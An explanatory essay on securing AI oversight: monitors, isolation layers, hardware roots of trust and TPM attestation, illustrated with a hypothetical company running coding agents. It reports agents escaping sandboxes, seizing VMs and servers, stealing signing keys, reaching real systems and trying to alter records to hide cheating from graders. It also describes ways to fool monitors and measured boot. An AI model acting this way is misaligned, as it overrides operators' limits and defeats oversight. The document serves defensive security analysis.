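# Dedicated hardware and software-only agents in securing AI oversight

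## What an AI oversight system does, and where its parts can run

An AI oversight system consists of the machines, software and people that observe an AI system, judge its actions, approve or refuse them, keep records and, if necessary, stop it. Companies need such systems because they now hand work to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools as well as answering questions. A coding agent, for example, reads a company's source code, edits files, runs commands and sends requests over the network, often unsupervised for long stretches. Some controls can run as ordinary software, but others may need a device that neither the agent nor anyone who has taken over its machine can rewrite.

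Suppose a software company runs many coding agents. A second language model, the monitor, reads what the agents do and rates their sessions for signs of misbehaviour. A log records their actions. Before the agents' code is released to the public, it must be signed with a signing key, a secret number that lets customers' machines check that the release came from the company. A network cut-off can disconnect the machines the agents run on.

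OpenAI operates something close to the monitoring part of such a system. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them staged by OpenAI's testers, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but this doesn't show how many problems both the monitor and employees missed.

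### Six functions

Oversight has six functions. Observing means collecting the agents' commands, file changes and network requests. Judging means deciding whether an action is acceptable, which the company does with its monitor. Authorising means allowing or refusing an action; a release, for instance, goes out only when someone or something uses the signing key. Recording means keeping the log. Stopping means halting an agent in the middle of its work, which the company does with its cut-off. Proving means giving a customer, auditor or regulator grounds to believe that the other five took place.

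*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends most of these for AI data centres. Under the draft, operators would log requests and model responses, look for anomalies, require a person's final approval for critical actions, and keep an audit trail that can serve as evidence of compliance.

It helps to distinguish these functions because a system can perform one without another. OpenAI's monitor observes and judges, but it checks sessions after the fact, so it doesn't authorise actions. The company hopes that a faster version could eventually check actions before they take effect. Conversely, a system can authorise actions with little judgment. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts.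 Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but Anthropic also found that users gave each prompt less attention as the number of prompts grew.

### Logical agents and dedicated hardware

A logical agent is an oversight component that exists only as code on general-purpose machines. It might be a permission gateway that checks requests against written rules, a classifier, or a language model that reviews actions. The term is broader than "AI agent" because it includes programs with no AI, such as a short rule-checking program.

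Dedicated hardware is a device, or a separate part of a chip, that performs a security function and that software on the overseen machine cannot alter. The last condition matters most. A chip on the server's own circuit board fails it if the server's software can replace the chip's firmware (the built-in program that runs it). A monitor on a second, ordinary server is still a logical agent, because that server will run whatever its administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, installs on it. However, it is better separated than a monitor on the overseen machine, which can make it considerably more secure.

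Some arrangements combine software with hardware protection. A monitor that runs inside a protected region of a processor can still have the same faults as any other software, but the hardware keeps other programs from changing it.

### The trusted computing base

In security engineering, the trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" means that the claim relies on these components, whether or not they deserve it. What the base includes depends on the exact claim, which is easy to overlook when a vendor calls a whole product secure.

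*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a coding agent inside a small virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and places a monitor outside it, on the host machine. Every file change and network request that would have an effect outside the virtual machine must pass through the monitor, which releases it, refuses it, or holds it while the agent keeps working and more evidence comes in. A written policy settles most cases, and by default a language model decides the doubtful ones.

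The first claim is that no effect leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it. The trusted computing base for this claim consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. It excludes the language model because hidden instructions in the untrusted text the model reads could mislead it. Even if the model decides every doubtful case wrongly, the claim still holds, because effects can leave only through the monitor.

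The stronger claim that no *unauthorised* effect gets out does depend on the language model, and Hempel and colleagues give measurements for it instead of a guarantee. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time with their system and 47.0% without it. A strict version left out the language model's fallible judgement and refused anything the policy alone could not authorise. It did about as well against attacks but completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 85.1% for the full system.

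Other designs draw the boundary in much the same place. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts the policy engine, the controls on the agent's environment and the audit records inside the base, and keeps language models and classifiers outside it. *AgentKernel* (2026) assumes the agent may be hostile and examines which components someone must trust to constrain it.

The company with the coding agents uses a language model as its main monitor, which is the kind of component these designs avoid relying on. Every action can appear in the log even if the monitor misses sabotage, but keeping sabotaged code from customers depends on how well the monitor detects it, unless people or other tests also check the code. Protected hardware would keep an attacker from altering the monitor, but it would not make the monitor better at spotting sabotage.

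Hempel and colleagues adopt an old requirement that the agent must be unable to tamper with or bypass the monitor, and that the monitor must be small enough for someone to validate. The monitor itself may be small, but the host it runs on usually includes a complete operating system, which they assume works correctly.

### A scale of separation

There are several arrangements between a check inside the agent's own program and a device in a locked cabinet. The table shows what still connects the oversight component to the system it oversees in each.

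| Degree of separation | What keeps the two apart | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Same process | The program's own checks | Memory, permissions, files and everything beneath them |
| Separate container | The operating system's kernel | The kernel, the processor and its firmware |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, with help from the processor | The hypervisor, the host, the processor and its firmware |
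| Enclave | The processor | The physical chip, its caches, and a host that schedules work and carries messages |
| Separate device | Its own processor and memory | Power, a data link, and the information that the overseen machine supplies |
| Physical disconnection | The absence of any link | The site, the staff, and whatever they carry across |

The first row describes many agents in their default state. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared widely used coding agents with conventional operating systems, mechanism by mechanism. Of 116 mechanisms in standard textbooks, 65 had no counterpart in the agents, and most of those were protections. The agents act with the full authority of the person who starts them. Checks are built into individual tools, so an action refused by one tool may still be allowed by another. The agent also writes its own audit log, which makes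 the log poor evidence against it.

Adding a reviewer does not by itself move an agent up the scale. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the classifier that can replace human approval as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". According to the same documentation, the product's built-in restriction on shell commands leaves its file tools running directly on the user's machine. Partial restrictions like this are common, and a buyer needs to check which of the agent's routes to the outside they cover.

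A container is a group of processes that the kernel, the core of the operating system, limits to a restricted set of files and network connections. All containers on a machine share one kernel. In July 2026, Red Hat tested a set-up in which a tool named OpenShell controlled an agent's network requests and file access, but OpenShell's enforcing parts ran on the same kernel as the agent. An attack on a known kernel flaw compromised the host, and it required only the ability to run an unprivileged program in the container. The same attack failed when Red Hat put each agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel. However, the virtual machine alone did not stop secrets from leaving over the network, whereas OpenShell blocked the connection because its destination was not on the approved list. Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product, so its choice of attacks is not neutral, but the design itself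 creates the dependence on a shared kernel, regardless of the test results.

The isolation between virtual machines depends on software as well as hardware, although vendors often present it as "hardware isolation". Modern processors have a restricted mode for guest systems and check each guest's memory accesses against a set of tables. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, writes those tables, and the processor enforces any mistakes in them. The hypervisor also decides which devices each guest can use and answers the requests that a guest cannot handle alone. Red Hat describes the boundary as the processor's virtualisation features, "enforced by the hypervisor". Guo and Tomlinson accordingly list hypervisor flaws and escapes from virtual machines among the threats to AI data centres, while Hempel and colleagues exclude such escapes from their guarantees.

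A virtual machine still gives protection, particularly when the important controls sit outside it. Anthropic built Cowork, its agent for office work, with six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained complete control inside the virtual machine. The user's credentials also stay on the host. However, this isolation made the agent harder to observe, because corporate customers' security software runs on the host and could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

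These container and virtual-machine designs isolate the overseen agent, but whoever controls the host still controls the oversight. An enclave can isolate the monitor instead. It is a part of a processor's memory and execution closed to the machine's operating system and hypervisor, so even the host's administrator cannot simply read or rewrite what runs there. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of this technology for AI agents, cautions that the host can still delay the enclave, starve it of resources or shut it down, and that patterns in timing and cache use can leak information. Because the host can shut the monitor down, running it in an enclave is only useful if the agents also stop when the monitor stops responding.

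A separate device does not depend on the host to run its code. Many servers already contain one, called a baseboard management controller. It is a small processor on the main circuit board that lets administrators monitor the machine and turn it off and on, whatever state its operating system is in, so it suits the stopping function well. However, Guo and Tomlinson note that researchers have found weaknesses in these controllers that allow full remote access or a crossing into the host, so a separate chip does not automatically qualify as dedicated hardware. Even a secure device can be given false data. If it signs whatever file the server sends, an attacker who controls the server can get a false file signed without compromising the device.

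Software cannot subvert a link that has been physically disconnected, but disconnection also stops much of the agents' work, because agents built on the leading models usually reach the model over a network. Even Hempel and colleagues exempt that connection from their monitor's control, assuming that the model's provider does not collude with an attacker. For the company, disconnection is therefore a measure to hold in reserve, and its value depends on who or what can carry it out in time.

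### Three adversaries

How much separation a component needs depends on which attackers it has to withstand. A remote intruder starts with no access and must find a flaw in exposed software, steal a password, or plant instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read (prompt injection).

The overseen AI already has permission to run code and use the network, which is why Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as "insiders", alongside employees and contractors. It may work around a restriction without any hostile aim. For example, Anthropic has seen its models escape a restricted environment to complete a task.

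An operator or human insider with administrator's rights or physical access to the machine can replace the monitor, edit the log, pull out a cable or open the case. Anthropic divides the risks into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside, with no separate category for a hostile operator, perhaps because it is describing how it protects its own products. Forough and colleagues do include a hostile operator, who controls the hypervisor and the physical configuration, and say that enclaves exist chiefly to defeat this adversary. They still treat invasive physical attacks on the chip as a remaining risk.

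Real attacks can combine the three. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in an authorised internal exercise, persuaded a colleague by email to give Claude Code a harmful set of instructions. The agent sent credentials out of the machine in 24 of 25 attempts. The attacker needed only an employee's cooperation and no technical access. Defences based on the user's intent failed because the instructions did come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, on which files it can read and where it can send data, would have stopped the attack.

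How well the company's choices protect it depends on the adversary. Running the monitor on the host and the agents in virtual machines is a reasonable defense against an intruder who has so far only managed to influence an agent. It also works against the agents themselves, as long as the hypervisor is not compromised and the log and signing key are also outside the virtual machines. It offers almost no protection against a dishonest administrator, who runs the hypervisor and can change the monitor's instructions and delete log entries. If the signing key is stored in an ordinary file, the administrator can also copy it and sign releases elsewhere.

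## The argument that software alone cannot secure oversight

A dishonest administrator can defeat the company's monitor without finding any fault in it, simply because he controls the machine it runs on. The argument for moving parts of oversight into hardware extends this to any intruder or AI agent that gains the same control:

1. A monitor is only as trustworthy as the layers beneath it, which include the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware.
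2. Capable AI agents or intruders can gain control of those layers.
3. Whoever controls those layers can silence the monitor or falsify what it sees and reports.
4. Some oversight functions must therefore rest on something that those layers cannot change.

A software monitor depends on the layers beneath it. The operating system loads the monitor's code, gives it processor time and delivers the data it reads. An attacker who controls the operating system can stop the monitor, but someone may notice that its alerts have stopped. The attacker usually gains more by leaving the monitor running and altering its code, showing it a harmless version of events, or editing its alerts before they leave the machine.

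Security engineers commonly respond by enforcing controls one layer lower. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* advises companies to restrict coding agents through the operating system, because these agents run arbitrary code by design. It also recommends giving the agent's sandbox (the restricted environment it works in) a kernel separate from the host's. An agent that has taken over its own sandbox then can't reach the controls, but the controls now depend on the host and the hypervisor. This dependence on lower layers ends only at a component that nothing above it can rewrite.

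Whether agents can take over these layers is an empirical question. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for a hypervisor to hold dangerous AI models, assumed that a rogue model might study the hypervisor or the underlying hardware to subvert the hypervisor's controls later. AI laboratories' own incident reports began to provide evidence in 2026.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on their ability to exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its released models carry. Many of the agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident and hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate its key findings.

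Each agent worked in a container with no direct internet access. But it could reach a package server, an internal service that supplies software components, and that server could reach the internet. The agents also used the server to leave messages for one another.

| Date in 2026 | What failed | What the agents gained | When staff acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | The package server's limits on outgoing requests | Internet access | A team noticed at about that time, but nobody mounted an effective response |
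| 26 June | The package server's permission checks | Administrator's control of the server | 5 July, after the server had crashed |
| 8–9 July | The rebuilt package server, and the container around an agent | Internet access again, and full control of the virtual machine that held the container | 19–20 July |
| 19 July | The kernel of a server, and the protection of stored credentials | Administrator's control of a research cluster | The same day and the next |

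There is strong evidence that agents can take over the layers a monitor might run on. On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI's outer network controls then blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent later got round them through the package server. By 19 July agents had obtained credentials connected with OpenAI's cloud services for storing secrets and managing identities. At Hugging Face they went from running code on a single worker to administrative control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

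OpenAI's staff were much slower. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned them of suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the crash in July, they found the compromise, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 11 days after that. Containment came nearly eight weeks after the first unintended internet access.

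Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is harsher in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, pointing out that OpenAI rebuilt the package server without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel. Protected hardware would not have helped with the June alert, since the staff had accurate information and misjudged it.

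The problem continued after July. Green notes that OpenAI announced another pause in training in September, after an agent found an unintended way to reach a chatbot outside the company. He also says Google "coaxed" its Gemini model into attacking some websites. If Google prompted the attacks, they are evidence that the model can attack websites, but not that it can break through a boundary meant to contain it.

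The conditions at OpenAI made a breakout unusually likely. The test rewarded hacking and included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Attempts became rarer, but the argument depends on what agents can do when they try. An intruder using a comparable model could also leave those instructions out.

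### Whether the agents corrupted a monitor

OpenAI has stronger evidence that models gain control of a machine than that they use that control against a monitor. Some models tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide their cheating from the automatic graders, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. It also found little evidence that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers.

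OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and these might have caught the agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors did not cover these tests, but the version now in use would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitors knowing what the agents had done. Even so, the most obvious missing protection was ordinary software monitoring.

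The package server is a better example of how control of one component can corrupt others. Agents made it store their own software under the name of a trusted test component, so any machine that requested the component could have received the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. Agents also copied the key the server used to sign administrators' credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found the key material and made themselves administrators again. The server accepted their credentials because the signature was valid.

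If the agents can use the signing key but not copy it, they can't make new credentials once they lose access to the server. This is an advantage of keeping the key in a separate device, although agents that control the server might still get the device to sign for them while they have access.

The incident confirms that agents can gain the necessary control, and that a compromised service can give false information to components that rely on it. It does not show agents disabling a monitor. OpenAI nevertheless advises companies to assume that models may attack "the control environment itself", which seems sensible because its agents have already attacked graders and taken over servers.

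### Virtual machines as a boundary

The company's present design, with its monitor on the host, fails if an agent escapes from its virtual machine.

Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a warning from the security firm Trail of Bits that escapes from virtual machines are now a practical concern. The firm describes the success of GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, and concludes that "an off-the-shelf VM is not enough" to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. An ordinary virtual machine imitates many devices, including ones the agent doesn't need, and each device, even a display, adds code in which the agent might find a flaw.

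The warning is narrower than Schneier's introduction to it, "It won't work." A reader's comment under his post quotes a passage, apparently by the same tester, about Firecracker, a virtual-machine system with few features and a security-focused design. The agent froze the machine but did not escape. The tester said the agent might have escaped with more time, but considered Firecracker a much harder target.

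This suggests that the company could improve its security considerably by choosing a smaller hypervisor and removing unused features, without buying special hardware. OpenAI also moved in this direction, and now requires high-risk code from its models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. However, even if an agent cannot escape its virtual machine, it may be able to freeze the host. A monitor on that host would then stop and be unable to raise an alarm, so another machine would have to detect that it had stopped.

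### Misconfiguration

Many breaches need no attack on the lower layers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the tests, Claude was asked to break into fictional targets and told that it had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner that ran the test environment. Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not have to break any isolation to reach the real systems.

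The consequences were still serious. In one case Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it. The earliest incidents took place in April, and Anthropic found them only on 23 and 24 July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

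The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the count later rose to four, all in environments from the same partner. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Until METR reports, the explanation of the cause comes largely from Anthropic.

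A hardware root of trust would not have corrected this mistake. If the test machines had contained a chip that recorded all the software they loaded, the record could have matched the approved software exactly, because no one had tampered with the software. Even if the record had included the network settings, someone would have needed to know which settings were correct, and Anthropic and its partner didn't realise that theirs were wrong.

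Anthropic's remedies were procedures and more software. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to check before every evaluation that the sandbox has no unintended connection. A new classifier watches for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal tests run in its own sandbox software. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources.

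That review is evidence that configuration errors are more common than true escapes, at least at Anthropic. In other incidents, no boundary failed. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Better isolation does not stop an agent from misusing a connection that the operator intends it to have.

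The OpenAI breach is harder to explain in this way. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, contends that the incident would have unfolded very differently in a properly configured sandbox. This is probably right, since OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the package server, had let that server reach the internet and had left a published kernel flaw open. But the agents also found several previously unknown flaws. A configuration check can confirm that a service has the intended settings and current updates, but not that it is free of undiscovered flaws.

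The same article presents a scale for grading sandboxes, on which a restriction scores three out of four if the kernel enforces it and no one can undo it. Such a restriction is a strong control on an ordinary program, but it is much less useful once an agent has taken over the kernel, which is the situation the argument for hardware is about.

The objection defeats any claim that hardware would have prevented most of the 2026 incidents. The company should check its network settings and make sure its monitor covers every agent before buying protected chips. Even with correct settings, it still has to decide what should keep working after an agent has exploited an unknown flaw.

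### Software with a mathematical proof

Another objection is that lower layers need not be full of flaws. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, far too many to verify completely. A microkernel is much smaller because it performs only the tasks that must have full control of the processor, such as separating programs' memory, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs.

The best-known example is seL4, which has roughly 10,000 lines of code. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a computer-checked proof that its C code behaves exactly as a mathematical specification requires. The proof rules out whole classes of faults that attackers exploit, such as writing beyond the end of a region of memory. Later proofs cover the translation of the code into machine instructions on some processors, and show that, in a suitable configuration, one program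 cannot read or change another's data without permission.

More capable models are better at finding flaws, but an agent confined by a kernel proven free of certain kinds of flaw could not use those kinds to break out, however skilled it was. Agents can therefore gain control of the layers beneath a monitor in common systems, but not necessarily in all software.

The guarantee has conditions, though. The original proof assumed that the processor, the start-up code, a small amount of hand-written machine-level code and the handling of the processor's caches were all correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be trustworthy, or other hardware must restrict them. The secrecy proofs do not cover information that leaks through timing. A correct kernel will also enforce a bad policy, so if someone gives an agent permission to write to the monitor's memory, the kernel will allow it.

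Researchers have also verified software closer to what companies already use. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, reorganised KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, into a small core and a larger set of untrusted services. They could then prove security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying the core alone. A companion paper, *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), applies the approach to memory protection on machines with several processors.

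A verified hypervisor would be a major improvement on the ordinary host in the software company's present design. It would protect the monitor from agents in other virtual machines, provided that the company had also configured the connections between them correctly. But the monitor would still be a language model, which needs a large body of software to run, usually including GPU drivers, and proving the hypervisor correct would not show that this software is correct.

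Systems with hardware protection still need verification. Some recent processors support confidential virtual machines, which do not have to trust the hypervisor. *VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) explains that removing the hypervisor from the trusted base means a new software module must provide security features to the guest. The paper presents a formally verified module that does this.

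The phrase "software alone" is slightly misleading because verified software always relies on hardware that behaves as the proof assumes. Protected hardware also usually runs software, which can contain mistakes. A proof applies only to the code that was verified, so anyone relying on it also has to know that the machine is running that code and not an altered copy.

### A monitor on another machine

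The simplest alternative to special hardware is a second ordinary server. The company could move its monitor and log there, give the server its own administrator accounts, and let the agents' machines send it records but not log in. An agent that took over its host would not automatically be able to change the monitor or delete records already sent.

OpenAI's experience gives this proposal some support. The monitoring tool that raised the alarm on 19 July was still working after agents had gained extensive control of the research environment, and their attempts to alter records did not reach the logs that monitors used. OpenAI concludes that companies need several overlapping, independent controls, and it is adding separate network restrictions inside the sandbox and across the wider cluster. It also wants to stop compromised machines from changing their own network boundaries. The agents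 had used credentials they had taken to create new points of entry from the internet to part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Putting the monitor on a second machine does not by itself make it independent. If both servers accept the same administrator's password, an agent that steals the password controls both. If both run the same unpatched system, one flaw may compromise both. Whoever controls a shared cloud account may also be able to replace either server. The OpenAI agents made the kind of move between machines that this design needs to prevent, partly by using credentials they found along the way.

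Like any separate device, the second server can receive false records from the overseen machine, or none. The company can reduce this risk by collecting some evidence elsewhere, such as by recording network traffic at a separate gateway. That would reveal an unexpected connection even if the machine's own log omitted it, but it would not show everything the agent did inside the machine.

The argument establishes that any function that must keep working after the overseen system is compromised has to depend on something the system's new controller cannot change. A well-separated server can meet this requirement against many agents and remote intruders, and a verified hypervisor may meet it on a single machine. An air gap can provide stronger separation where the work allows it. The argument does not establish that every oversight function needs a special device. For judging agents' behaviour,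 the quality of the monitor and the range of sessions it covers may matter more than dedicated hardware.

The dishonest administrator remains a problem if he manages both servers. Even with separate staff, the company has to know that the second server is still running the monitor the company installed. It can't rely on the server's own software to confirm this, because an intruder who replaced the monitor could also have replaced the program that reports what is running.

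## Hardware roots of trust: proving which software was loaded

To confirm that the second server is still running the right monitor, the company needs evidence that does not depend on the server's ordinary software. As Google explains in *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the way to get this evidence is to start with one small component there is good reason to trust, use it to check the next component, and let each checked component check the one after it.

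Engineers call the starting component a root of trust. Everyone who relies on the chain has to assume the root works correctly. Putting it in hardware makes this assumption more reasonable, because the server's software cannot rewrite the root's first instructions or read its secret key.

### From the first instruction to the monitor

A server starts in stages. The processor first runs firmware, which prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. The operating system then starts ordinary programs such as the monitor. An intruder who alters an early stage can alter everything that follows.

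Google's Titan chip is one example of how the chain can begin, and Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes its design as of January 2025. When the power comes on, Titan holds the server's main processor in reset so that it can't run anything. Titan then runs its own first program from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. That program checks the digital signature on Titan's updatable firmware and loads that firmware. Titan's firmware then checks the signature on the server's boot firmware, and Titan releases the processor only if that signature is valid.

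Titan can enforce this because it sits on the connection between the processor and the memory chip that stores the boot firmware. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, a Google paper, describes the same arrangement for network cards and for the baseboard management controllers found in many servers.

The chip also needs an identity, or an intruder could forge its reports. During manufacture, each Titan chip generates a random secret and burns it permanently into fuses. The chip derives its keys from this secret and gives out only a public key, which Google stores in a database. The equipment that supervises the process never receives the secret, and no people are in the room. The chip can then sign a statement with its private key, and Google can use the public key to confirm which chip signed it.

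The rest of the chain relies on measurement, which means computing a program's hash, a fixed-length number computed from the entire program. With a modern hash function, even a tiny change to the program produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same hash. Each stage measures the next one before starting it and sends the result to the root of trust.

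Secure boot refuses to run code that lacks a valid signature, while measured boot records whatever runs, including code that nobody approved. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe the ideal of trusted computing as a machine that hashes all software before executing it.

The company with the coding agents would want both secure boot and measured boot. The dishonest administrator could install an old version of the operating system with a known flaw. Because the vendor signed that version, secure boot would accept it unless someone had revoked it. Measured boot would record exactly which version started, but it wouldn't prevent the server from starting, and the record only helps if someone checks it. Google combines the two. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, its machines check the signatures of all their start-up software by default, and Titan can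 also block old versions that Google no longer authorises.

### Why a swapped monitor cannot hide

Ordinary servers usually store their measurements in a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that also holds keys and signs reports about what it stores. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes the specification as the *TPM 2.0 Library*, and a version of it is also an international standard.

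A TPM keeps measurements in special registers. Software can't simply write a value into one of them. It can only send the TPM a hash, and the TPM then updates the register by a fixed rule:

new register = H(old register ‖ hash of component)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The new value therefore depends on the latest component and everything recorded before it.

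Suppose the second server loads firmware F, an operating system S and the company's monitor M. Real machines spread their measurements over several registers, but this example uses a single register that starts at R₀, all zeros. The administrator then swaps M for an altered monitor, X.

| Component about to run | Register on the intended server | Register after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(F)) | R₁ |
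| Operating system | R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(S)) | R₂ |
| Monitor | R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(M)) | Q₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(X)) |

The two servers' values match until the last step. M and X have different hashes, so the TPM hashes different inputs and the final values differ. Osborn and Challener simplify by treating the hash function as one-to-one. Some different inputs must share an output, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but the scheme works as long as nobody can find such a collision. The older TPMs they describe use the SHA-1 hash function, for which researchers published a collision in 2017, so newer systems should use a stronger function such as SHA-256.

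Once X is running, it might try to restore the register to R₃. It can send the TPM any value v, but the register then becomes H(Q₃ ‖ v). X would need to find a v that makes this equal to R₃, and with SHA-256 a random search would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Sending H(M), the hash of the genuine monitor, doesn't work because it produces H(Q₃ ‖ H(M)), whereas R₃ is H(R₂ ‖ H(M)). Restarting the server clears the register, but it also starts the measurements again from the beginning.

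The monitor can't falsify its own measurement, because the operating system measured it before it ran. An altered operating system could report a false measurement of the monitor, but the firmware would already have recorded that the operating system was altered. The same reasoning applies to each earlier layer down to the root of trust, which has to be assumed trustworthy.

An intruder could defeat this check by starting the genuine operating system, taking control of it through a flaw, and only then loading X while sending the TPM the hash of M. The register would still end at R₃. A correct value is good evidence about the monitor only if the operating system had not been compromised when it took the measurement. This is a realistic concern because, in the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained control by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI had installed itself.

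### Checking the report from another machine

The server's software could still lie about what the register contains, so another machine has to obtain the value in a form that it can verify. This is attestation. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe the basic exchange, in which a verifier challenges a machine and receives an authenticated measurement. For the company, with a verifier on a third machine, it could work as follows:

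1. The verifier sends the monitor's server a new random number, the challenge.
2. The server's TPM signs the challenge and the register values with a private key that stays inside the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the reply contains its challenge.
4. It compares the register values with the ones the company calculated in advance from the approved software.
5. If they match, it encrypts a key for that server and sends it. If they don't, it sends nothing.

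The random challenge prevents the administrator from saving a genuine report on Monday, swapping the monitor on Tuesday, and passing off Monday's report as current. The verifier rejects the old report because it contains the wrong number.

If the gateway that carries out the agents' actions accepts only approvals signed with the released key, a swapped monitor can't approve anything, because it never receives the key. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes the same general use, assessing a system before giving it access to protected resources. But an intruder who takes over the server after the key arrives may be able to use the key.

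Google uses a variant that doesn't need a separate challenge each time a machine starts. Google Cloud explained in May 2024 that each production machine has a credential that other machines require before they exchange data with it. The machine stores the credential on disk in encrypted form, and Titan decrypts it only if the measurements match Google's policy. So if a machine can use its credential, that is evidence that it started with the intended software. A machine that starts with any other software can't join the others or receive work until Google's systems repair it.

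This arrangement also helps Google retire faulty software. When Google fixes a flaw in a kernel, it gives every machine a new credential that works only with the new version and revokes the old one. Machines that still run the faulty kernel then drop out of service.

Google can do the same when it finds a flaw in Titan's own firmware. Titan's hardware gives each version of the firmware access only to the keys for that version and earlier ones. If version 7 has a flaw, Google can issue credentials that require the key for version 8, and a chip still running version 7 can't open them. The owner of a root of trust can therefore repair some mistakes in it, although this method depends on the underlying hardware and the first code it runs being correct.

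### Roots of trust in data centres

A TPM is often a separate chip, which leaves the wires between it and the processor exposed. Google Cloud acknowledges that standard TPM designs can be vulnerable to an attacker who inserts a device on this connection, and its threat model includes someone doing this to obtain a machine's decrypted credential. The dishonest administrator might be able to try this if he can open the server, but a remote intruder or an AI agent would need help.

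One response is to build the root of trust into the processor. Caliptra is an open-source design for this purpose. Google Cloud describes it as a root of trust for measurement inside CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI chips). Caliptra measures the code and configuration of the chip that contains it and signs the results with a protected key. This makes it much harder for a rogue component elsewhere on the circuit board to supply false firmware unnoticed. Google uses Caliptra alongside Titan, which protects the start-up of the wider machine.

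The company can't adopt Titan for its own servers because only Google's infrastructure can use Titan's proprietary interfaces, according to Fenner and Andersen, two Google engineers. Those interfaces also caused trouble for Google when it wanted to use off-the-shelf hardware, so the engineers proposed adding similar features to TPMs. According to Google Cloud, the TPM specification now includes features that let a TPM attest to its own firmware version. The company would probably use the TPMs in its own servers or rely on its cloud provider's equivalent.

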